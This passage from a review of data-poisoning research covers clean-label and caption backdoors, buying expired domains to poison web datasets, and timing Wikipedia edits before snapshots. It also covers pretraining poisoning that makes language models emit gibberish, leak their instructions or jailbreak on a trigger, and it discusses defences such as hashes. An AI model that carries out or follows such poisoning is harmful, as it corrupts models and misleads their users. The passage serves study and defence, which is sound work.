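Correctly labelled poison can also cause a single chosen error without any trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a network to misclassify one particular image $t$, for instance a fish, as a dog. They started from a picture $b$ of a dog and searched for

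$$p = \arg\min_x \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b\rVert^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's internal description of an image just before its final layer. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps $p$ looking like the original dog, so a person will label it "dog". The first term makes it resemble the fish in the network's internal description. When the network learns to call $p$ a dog, it tends to call the fish a dog as well.

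Shafahi and colleagues made a network misclassify a chosen target image in all 1,099 trials, using one poisoned image among about 1,800 training images. The conditions favoured the attacker because they retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so the network was certain to fit the poisoned image. When they retrained every layer of a different network, a single poisoned image failed because the earlier layers changed and separated it from the target again. With 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

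Their attacker also had to know the network's parameters, though not its training data. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) proposed an attack meant to work without knowledge of the parameters, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from scratch.

### Captions and images that no one checks

Clean-label attacks matter less if no one checks the labels. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from images and captions gathered from the web. One network turns an image $a$ into a list of numbers $f(a)$, called an embedding, and another turns a caption $b$ into an embedding $g(b)$. Training raises the similarity $\langle f(a), g(b)\rangle$ for matching images and captions and lowers it for other pairs, a method called contrastive learning. To classify a photograph, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases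 such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned models of this kind by adding a small checkerboard patch to images and pairing them with captions about the target class. The captions serve as wrong labels. This attacker has less control than one who can assign labels, because training can also fit a poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, which made it easier for training to move the embeddings of the patched images instead.

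With 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million (0.01%), the backdoor worked 50% of the time. Making the model assign one chosen image to one chosen class out of 1,000 took fewer poisoned pairs, and three (0.0001%) were enough in 40% of the 32 models trained. Clean accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the poisoned models.

Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the size of the dataset. Because measuring success rates would have taken too much computation, they measured how much more similarly the model represented two images when both had the patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect was about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75, the effect stayed about the same up to about a million pairs but was weaker at two and three million.

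This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, at least above some minimum. The results for attacks meant to cause a single chosen error fit this pattern less well. In a different dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time, half as often as three pairs had among three million.

In semi-supervised learning, developers label a few images, and the model guesses labels for a much larger unlabelled set and trains on its own guesses. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, exploited this to make a model misclassify a chosen target image. The attacker adds a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a correctly labelled example of the desired class into the target. The model gives the first images the example's label because they resemble it, and the label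 then spreads along the series to the target.

Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images succeeded in 67% of trials, averaged over three datasets and three training methods. More accurate methods were more vulnerable, perhaps because they learn more from unlabelled data. For these attacks, the attacker had to know at least one labelled example. Without that knowledge, about half of the attacks succeeded when 1% of the images were poisoned. The experiments give little evidence on whether success depends on the fraction or the number of poisoned images, because Carlini scaled the number with the size of the dataset. At 0.1%, the attack used about 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and about 600 in a larger dataset of house numbers, and it worked about equally well on both.

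Carlini did not attempt a backdoor, but others have planted them using unlabelled images. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) describes earlier attacks that add the trigger to a small set of images from the target class. Contrastive learning on images alone trains a model to give similar embeddings to different crops or distortions of the same image. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the model learns the trigger and the ordinary features of these images together, which ties the trigger to the class without any label. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) still describes contrastive learning as susceptible to backdoors.

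### Text

Backdoors in text classifiers followed those in image classifiers. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) inserted a trigger sentence at random places in the training texts. *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2020) poisoned 1% of the data used to fine-tune the language model BERT and reached success rates above 80%.

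Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, chose triggers that ordinary people might write, such as the title of a James Bond film. They attacked a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, trained on 67,439 examples. They added 50 negative sentences that contained the title but were labeled "positive". The classifier then classified every negative test sentence about the film as positive, while its accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 points.

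A developer who noticed the problem could search the training data for the title and delete the poison. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues made poison that doesn't contain the trigger. If $D_p$ is the poison and $D_c$ the clean data, the attacker looks for the $D_p$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}\Big(\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D_c \cup D_p;\, \theta)\Big).$$

The inner part is the developer's training, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the resulting model is from the target behaviour on sentences with the trigger. Solving this exactly would require training a new model for every candidate. Wallace and colleagues instead estimated the effect of a single training step and used the estimate to replace each example's words one by one until none of the trigger's words remained. With 50 of these concealed examples, the attack on the film title succeeded 49% of the time.

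They also poisoned a language model while fine-tuning it on about 50,000 Reddit comments, so that it would write negative text about the iPhone. This was harder than flipping a classifier's answer. It took about 50 poison examples that named the phone to have any effect, and 150 concealed examples made nearly 20% of the model's outputs negative.

### Counts and rates compared

The table gives a main result from each line of work. For backdoors, success means the attack success rate, and for single errors, it means the share of attempts that made the model misclassify the chosen image as intended.

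| Setting | Dataset size | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: backdoor, faces with sunglasses | about 600,000 | 57 | 0.0095% | about 90% |
| Tsipras and colleagues: backdoor, correct labels | 50,000 | 75 | 0.15% | over 50% for half the classes |
| Wallace and colleagues: backdoor, film title in the poison | 67,439 | 50 | 0.074% | 100% |
| Wallace and colleagues: backdoor, concealed poison | 67,439 | 50 | 0.074% | 49% |
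| Carlini and Terzis: backdoor, captioned images | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Shafahi and colleagues: single error, last layer retrained | about 1,800 | 1 | 0.056% | 100% |
| Shafahi and colleagues: single error, all layers retrained | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| Carlini: single error, unlabelled images, most vulnerable method | about 50,000 | about 50 | 0.1% | 7 of 8 attempts |
| Carlini and Terzis: single error, captioned images | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |

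Among the backdoor attacks, dataset size varies by a factor of 60, but the number of poisoned examples varies by a factor of only six. Large datasets therefore explain much of why the lowest poisoning rates are so low. This comparison is rough because the tasks, models and success rates differ, and the fixed-count experiment by Carlini and Terzis is better evidence.

### Why a few consistent examples are enough

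Manoj and Blum analysed a linear classifier in which the trigger uses a feature that real inputs lack. Their analysis helps to explain how a model can learn a rule from a few dozen examples when thousands or millions of others are unrelated to it. Their theorem also requires the trigger to leave the useful features unchanged and always push the unused one in the same direction.

Suppose the classifier gives the trigger feature a weight $c$, which starts at zero. On a clean image the feature is zero, so training on that image doesn't change $c$. Each poisoned image moves $c$ in the same direction, because the trigger always comes with the same label. If the size of the training steps stays the same, one pass through the data with a given number of poisoned images moves $c$ about as far with three million clean images as with 50,000. By contrast, updates to the weight of a feature that occurs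 equally often in every class would largely cancel out.

Carlini and Terzis found that the best way to place the patch depends on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, the model learned the patch if it was always in the same corner but not if its position varied. Varying the position worked better once there were more than about 300 pairs, and the backdoor then responded to the patch anywhere in the image.

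The linear picture leaves out some features of real training, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Many developers use it, including Carlini and Terzis. Long stretches of clean data might therefore weaken what the model learned from a few poisoned examples, which could be why 75 pairs lost some of their effect in the largest datasets. Carlini and Terzis did not test this explanation.

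A model also needs spare capacity to learn the extra rule, and Manoj and Blum prove that a model with more spare capacity can hold several backdoors at once. In the experiments by Carlini and Terzis, the attack never worked on a model with one million parameters, worked erratically at five million and consistently at 30 million. These results are consistent with the formula from Manoj and Blum, even though it requires more poisoned examples for richer models, because the formula gives a number that is sure to be enough and a real attack may need far fewer.

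Their theorem covers only mislabelled poison. The explanation from Tsipras and colleagues fits correctly labelled poison better. Standard training algorithms respond most strongly to examples the network gets wrong, and the altered birds remain hard to classify until the network starts to use the trigger.

### Access to the dataset

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Chen and colleagues justified this by imagining an insider on the data collection team. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave images on the web and wait for a program to collect them, and Carlini and Terzis wrote that anyone able to post images online could carry out their attack. But a posted image reaches a training set only if a crawler finds it, the maintainers' filters let it through, and, when the dataset is only a list of addresses, the image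 is still there when users download it.

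## How an outsider could alter web-scale datasets

An attacker who posts an image and waits for a crawler has to guess which parts of the web a dataset will include. Carlini and colleagues showed, in a study released in 2023 and published at a security conference in 2024, that an attacker can often find out which pages to change and, in some cases, when to change them. The maintainers of a distributed dataset publish its list of addresses, and the curators of some centralized datasets announce when they will take the next snapshot.

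### A small budget and no inside help

Carlini and colleagues assumed a relatively unskilled attacker with little money, who can change what a small number of web addresses serve. This attacker has no contact inside the project and knows only what the maintainers publish. The maintainers and the people who write the download software are assumed to be honest. The attacker can't add or remove addresses in the dataset's list, or alter the captions or labels that go with them. Carlini and colleagues left out attackers who break into websites or tamper with unencrypted traffic, because these abilities would only make the attacks easier.

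Split-view poisoning also requires that users don't check that the content they download matches what the maintainers saw. Frontrunning poisoning requires that moderators take some time to notice and undo a malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues found that these conditions held for nearly all modern web-scale datasets.

### Buying expired domains

Website owners lease their domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can take over the name. The new holder decides what every old address under that name returns. A dataset that lists one of those addresses still pairs it with the original caption, so anyone who downloads the dataset later gets the old caption with whatever image the new holder serves. The new holder doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset. Criminals had already been buying expired domains for other purposes, such as serving malware to websites that still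 loaded software from them.

To find expired domains that an attacker could buy, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten image datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was selling it directly, which excluded names held by speculators. They calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. The figures in the last column are lower bounds.

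| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
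| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The three oldest datasets contain faces with names, and the others contain images with captions. The three largest together make up LAION-5B.

Older datasets have more expired domains, so an attacker who buys those domains can control a larger share of the images. But $1,000 could buy control of far more images in the large datasets, about 200,000 in LAION-400M and 750,000 in COYO-700M, compared with about 600 in FaceScrub. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, the large datasets are cheaper to attack.

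New datasets are exposed too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image links, and some of the first domains they visited had expired in the meantime.

The study's best-known figure is that, at July 2023 domain registration prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for one year.

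### Who was still downloading the images

Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. Many of these datasets were several years old, and researchers might have been reusing existing copies. To check whether people were still downloading the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for a year from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with an error, so nobody received altered data. The home pages explained the study and offered to return each domain to its former owner, but no owner replied.

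The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. Carlini and colleagues counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images they controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for listed images. For CC-3M, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 computers to 64. By this measure, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month. The paper puts the total for all the datasets at more than 800 downloads, though that passage gives the period as six months rather than a year.

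The datasets with billions of images had fewer full downloads than the smaller recent ones. People mostly used them as a source for selections such as LAION-Aesthetics, whose images come almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. A poisoned image in the larger dataset would reach users of a selection only if it had been selected.

### Testing the attack on a trained model

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis poisoned image-caption models using a dataset of three million pairs and an attacker who could write the captions. Carlini and colleagues later tested whether poisoning would still work on a dataset more than 100 times as large if the attacker had to accept the existing captions. They trained one CLIP-style model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced some of the images.

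In one set of attacks, researchers tried to make the model misclassify a chosen picture. They picked ten classes, such as apples, and for each found 1,000 captions that mentioned the class and belonged to images on domains that were for sale. They then replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture. Training moves that picture's embedding towards those of captions about apples, so the model may classify it as an apple. This worked for six of the ten classes.

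The other set of attacks targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter blocks images whose embeddings lie close to those of certain sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts. Carlini and colleagues picked ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions labeled unsafe in the dataset. The filter then wrongly flagged at least nine of the ten pictures.

Each attack used 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attacks caused errors on chosen pictures and involved no trigger, so none of them planted a backdoor. To save computation, Carlini and colleagues ran all 20 attacks on the same model, so the success rates come from a single training run.

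For $60, an attacker could buy the cheapest 0.01% of LAION-400M's 408 million images, whatever their captions. That is about 40,800 images, some 40 times as many as each attack used. But an attacker who wants a picture classified as an apple needs images whose captions already mention apples, and those may be spread over many domains. Carlini and colleagues therefore allowed up to $1,000 for the domains in each set of attacks. They also considered only classes that appeared in at least 1,000 captions for images on cheap domains. For a subject that captions rarely mention, there may not be enough suitable images for sale.

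The test adds little evidence on whether the rate or the number of poisoned examples matters. Carlini and colleagues used over 300 times as many poisoned images as Carlini and Terzis had needed for single errors, at a rate only two and a half times as high, and succeeded somewhat more often. This is only weak support for the rate, because they didn't look for the smallest number that would work and their attacker couldn't control the captions.

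### A search for earlier attacks

Anyone could have bought expired domains for this purpose before 2023. To check whether someone had, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for past attacks on CC-3M, for which the original images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, one fitted the pattern of an attack, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files turned up two more candidates. In both cases the owner had only let the registration lapse temporarily, and the site had saved its images in a new format.

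LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files, only their embeddings. Judging by the embeddings, 183 million of its images had changed by August 2022, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This is decent evidence that no one made a large, crude attack before late 2022. A small attack could easily have gone unnoticed among so many harmless changes, especially if the attacker made the new images resemble the old ones. It might also have worked, since a test using 1,000 images out of 408 million succeeded.

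### Hashes and the images they discard

Hashes can protect datasets against split-view poisoning, as they protect model files against tampering. The maintainers publish the hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ of each image $x_i$ next to its address, and the download software keeps the image $x_i'$ that it later finds there only if $H(x_i') = h_i$. If $H$ is a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a different image with the same hash.

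Before the study, only the two oldest face datasets came with such hashes, and most users ignored them. Carlini and colleagues looked at six popular download programs for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check the hashes. For PubFig, the user had to start the check separately.

Reviewers at the conference objected that the attack works only on datasets distributed without hashes, a standard protection, and so doesn't expose a fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They compared their attack to common software flaws that programmers know how to prevent but often don't. Three more datasets (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) were released without hashes after the first version of the paper, which supports their reply.

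Maintainers also have a good reason to hesitate over strict hash checks, because website owners often resize, crop or recompress their images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the files from 2018. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images, nearly all presumably harmless, and left a third of the original dataset.

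Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, stay the same when an image changes only slightly, so checking images against them would keep more of the data. But they offer little protection, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added exact hashes to their datasets. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their server. They say LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional too, because many users care more about accuracy than security.

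LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, later used the hashes to find links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. It had withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found such links in the dataset. LAION (2024) reported that it had computed the hashes in March 2023 in response to the poisoning study, which allowed it to compare them with lists from child-protection organisations without opening any of the images. It removed 2,236 links and released the result as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries.

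LAION expects the old hashes to keep new images out of Re-LAION-5B, but this works only for users who check their downloads against them. A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since the hash was computed. LAION-5B comes from web pages crawled up to September 2022. If LAION hashed fresh downloads in March 2023 rather than stored copies, any image replaced between the crawl and the hashing would have received a valid hash.

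Hashes don't help either when the text people see in a file differs from the text software extracts from it. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studied PDFs with this mismatch and found many PDF readers and language-model services vulnerable. A person who checks such a PDF sees nothing wrong, and its hash is correct because the file never changed. The defences the study tested required fairly few resources but stopped only some of the attacks.

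### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but an attacker can't expect to control a page for long. About half of the malicious edits that editors undo are removed within five minutes. However, Wikipedia forbids crawling and offers regular snapshots instead, so developers train on those. A malicious edit therefore only needs to be live when its page is copied for the snapshot.

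In 2022, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month and published the start time. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Because the programs ran at about the same speed each time, an outsider could estimate when they would reach a particular article from when they had reached it in the previous snapshot. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could predict this time to within an hour on average. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour, so a malicious edit could still be in place when the article was copied.

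A malicious edit can miss the snapshot in two ways. If the attacker makes it too late, the program has already copied the page. If they make it too early, an editor may undo it first. For a set of articles $D$, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is

$$A = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}(1 - r_i)(1 - l_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the chance that an editor reverts the edit to article $i$ before the program copies it, and $l_i$ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier increases $r_i$, and editing later makes it more likely that $l_i$ is 1. Carlini and colleagues didn't know the exact copying times, so they used the earliest possible time to judge whether an edit was late and the latest possible time to judge whether someone would have reverted it. With the best compromise, $A$ came to 6.5%.

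The 6.5% figure is the share of attempted edits that succeed, about one in 15, but later work often treats it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, says that 6.5% of English Wikipedia is modifiable under a conservative estimate. To alter that much, an attacker would have to make a malicious edit to every article within about a day. Carlini and colleagues expected the real figure to be lower, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals' internet addresses. They had also picked the best timing with hindsight. However, they assumed a single attempt per article, and an attacker targeting only a few articles could try again.

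The researchers did not test any of this by editing Wikipedia, because they considered that unethical. Instead, they estimated how quickly edits are reverted by searching editors' comments in 18 months of recorded edits for words such as "revert".

Wikipedia editions in other languages were often easier targets. Of the 35 that Carlini and colleagues analysed, 22 had a higher estimated poisoning rate than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so copying times are easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. One version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Limits on editing apply to these editions too, and Carlini and colleagues thought such high poisoning rates were unlikely ever to occur.

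Wikipedia now makes up a much smaller part of some training sets. It supplied over 75% of the words for the original English BERT, but Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mixture. If an attacker replaced the whole text of 6.5% of those pages, the poison would make up about 0.003% of the tokens. Text extraction and quality filtering might remove some of it before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that the 2024 study didn't track the poison through those steps.

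### Random order and a delay for review

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences that force an attacker to keep a malicious edit in place for longer. In one, Wikipedia would copy its articles in random order, so that nobody knows when a given page will be copied. Wikipedia's editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, a randomly timed malicious edit would fail for about 90% of articles. This protection would be weaker if the attacker used several accounts to restore the edit each time someone removed it.

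The more thorough defence is to copy the pages, wait, and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing the snapshot. Only trusted editors' changes should count, or an attacker could use the delay to remove good text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. It would also delay the snapshot by a day. Both defences work less well for articles and languages that few people watch.

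Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness when Carlini and colleagues reported it. It has since dropped its mid-month snapshot, apparently for other reasons. The change took effect in January 2026, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two, but the date is still public. A staff member gives it as the 1st in *SQL metadata files problem*, also on Phabricator.

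Wikimedia also began publishing a new kind of export, built from a table of every page's current text that it updates daily. The table is meant to simplify integration and reduce computing (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The new method may make it harder to predict when each article will be copied, because the export no longer visits the live articles one by one. But the older system still produces the file of current articles, an obvious choice for anyone assembling training text. Wikimedia's public records of these changes mention neither a random order nor a delay for review.

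The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can use these to confirm that they have received exactly what Wikimedia published. The hashes do not protect against frontrunning, because a malicious edit would already be in the file when Wikimedia computes the hash.

A less predictable schedule would inconvenience people who have nothing to do with AI. When the mid-month snapshot disappeared without notice, one volunteer complained that this had broken their workflow. Developers can avoid the public schedule by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers a live feed of changes and snapshots on a schedule the customer controls. An attacker who doesn't know that schedule can't time an edit to match it.

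Neither defence affects edits that reviewers accept. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how the work of a group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians influenced language models. Its members added factual material on animal welfare that followed Wikipedia's rules and survived the usual review. Few people would call that poisoning, but an attacker who made plausible changes slowly could also pass review. Carlini and colleagues warned of edits that look valid to people and matter only to a machine.

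### What governments recommend

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued non-binding guidance that covers both attacks. *AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, 2025) describes them as viable threats that need no sophisticated methods, and takes most of its figures and defences from Carlini and colleagues. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, including government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

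For lists of addresses, the agencies recommend that curators publish a hash for every item and that users discard whatever doesn't match. They also recommend that curators periodically download the items again and remove or flag any that have changed. The agencies do not discuss how much harmless data these checks would remove, although strict checking would have eliminated two thirds of CC-3M. For Wikipedia and similar sources, they recommend taking snapshots of pages in a random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. They advise developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

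They also suggest adding more clean data, so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model forgets what it learned from them. But extra data may do little against attacks whose success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

The agencies give less guidance on general web crawls such as Common Crawl. A crawl has no trusted original to compute hashes from and no moderators to undo malicious changes, and web pages often change completely for innocent reasons. The main recommendation, again from Carlini and colleagues, is to look for agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but a developer who applied the rule strictly would lose everything that appears on only one site. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly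 not to use it until better safeguards exist. They consider it impractical to prescribe exact filtering methods for the companies that train large models on such data, and ask those companies only for their best efforts.

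## Poisoning a fixed share of a language model's training data

An attacker who can get altered pages into a training set still needs to know how many are needed to change the model. Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers studying this question for large language models usually measured the poison as a percentage of the training data.

### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

The early experiments poisoned post-training, which takes far less computation than pretraining. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns to follow written instructions from examples of many tasks. Some developers gathered such examples from the public. OpenAI used prompts that people had typed into its online interface, and the academics who built the Super-NaturalInstructions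 collection invited anyone to contribute.

Wan and colleagues tried to make a language model classify any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Five datasets were about the sentiment of a text and five about whether it was abusive. They added negative texts that mentioned Bond but were labelled "positive" to five of the ten datasets. With 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the total, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning Bond. The test texts came from 13 datasets not used in training, so the backdoor also worked on tasks the attacker had not poisoned. Poisoned examples with correct labels were less effective, with a success rate of 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400.

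In a more ambitious attack, they tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of tasks. With two poisoned tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With 36 poisoned tasks, it lowered scores by at least 42.9 points, and the model often answered with a single character.

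These models went through their training data many times. The Bond experiment used ten passes, and after two passes the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time. A model sees most documents once or a few times during pretraining, so the figure of 100 examples may not apply there.

An outsider would also find it hard to place the examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on post-training need access to a stage that ordinary web users can't reach, and companies often check post-training data by hand. Someone who only publishes web pages has a better chance with pretraining data.

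### Four attacks on pretraining

Poisoning experiments on pretraining are expensive because each one requires training a new model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, reports the first to test whether the poison still affects a model after it has been made into a chatbot. The paper came out as a preprint in October 2024 and appeared at a conference in 2025. The team trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of these tokens, or 100 million, were poison.

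Their attacker can add any text up to that limit but can't choose when the model sees it, and knows nothing about the model's design or post-training. Chatbots receive conversations in a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, and each developer has its own, so the attacker can't know which layout the model will use. Zhang and colleagues wrote the poison as conversations in the layouts of five existing models, none of which matched the one they later used themselves. The attack could therefore succeed only if the model carried the behaviour over to a layout that the poison didn't use.

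They tested four aims, three of which involve a trigger.

| Aim | Trigger | Target behaviour | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Writes gibberish | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeats the text it was given | Share of that text in the answer |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | Complies with harmful requests | Share of answers that a safety classifier calls unsafe |
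| Belief manipulation | No | Prefers a chosen product or false claim | Probability of the preferred answer compared with its opposite |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity above 100 means that this probability is below 1% for a typical token. Zhang and colleagues used a separate, clean model to compute it.

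### What was left after post-training

Zhang and colleagues then turned the models into assistants by fine-tuning them on examples of helpful and harmless answers. They also applied direct preference optimisation, a kind of preference training that makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with a clean model. This is a low standard, but not all four attacks met it, and the effects of those that did varied widely in size.

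The denial-of-service attack was the strongest. The finished assistants wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, but did so no more often than clean models when the trigger was absent.

Context extraction could let an attacker steal a company's hidden instructions to its chatbot, or private information in them. A carefully worded request can already extract some of this text from a clean model, so Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger with the best of up to ten attempts at such a request. The trigger extracted more from the larger models but less from the 604-million-parameter one.

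The belief manipulation attack targeted 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The models trained on 40 questions about each pair and were tested on ten others. Poisoned models of every size shifted towards the attacker's side. However, the test compares the probabilities of two prepared sentences, so it shows that a model leans further towards the false claim than before, but not how often an assistant would make the claim in its own words.

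Jailbreaking failed, as the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones. They had not reliably learned the behaviour even before safety training, because 0.1% of poison was too little to teach them to answer harmful questions coherently. They did react to the trigger, but often with rambling nonsense. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether safety training removes backdoors. The conference version gives this explanation for the failure, correcting the preprint, in which Zhang and colleagues wrote that the attack had not survived safety training. The preprint contrasted this result with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues had fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that safety training left them in place.

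Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest effective poisoning rate only for denial of service, their strongest attack. They trained models of all five sizes at rates from 0.1% down to 0.0001%. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or one million tokens. The often-quoted claim that 0.001% is enough comes from this result, and it applies to making a model write gibberish. Subtler attacks may need more poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised a very small model's preference for the promoted side by only 1.8 percentage points after fine-tuning.

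### Wikipedia's share of the training data

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could probably poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset from which they drew their text, and according to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the two figures to get about 0.27% of the whole dataset.

This overestimates how much an attacker could poison, because the 6.5% is only the share of attempted edits that would succeed. For Olmo 3, whose training data contains a much smaller share of Wikipedia text, the same multiplication gives about 0.003%, which is far below 0.1% but still above the lowest rate at which the gibberish attack worked.

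### Whether larger models learn poison more readily

Larger models might be easier to poison, since they need fewer examples to learn most things. The evidence from these years is mixed.

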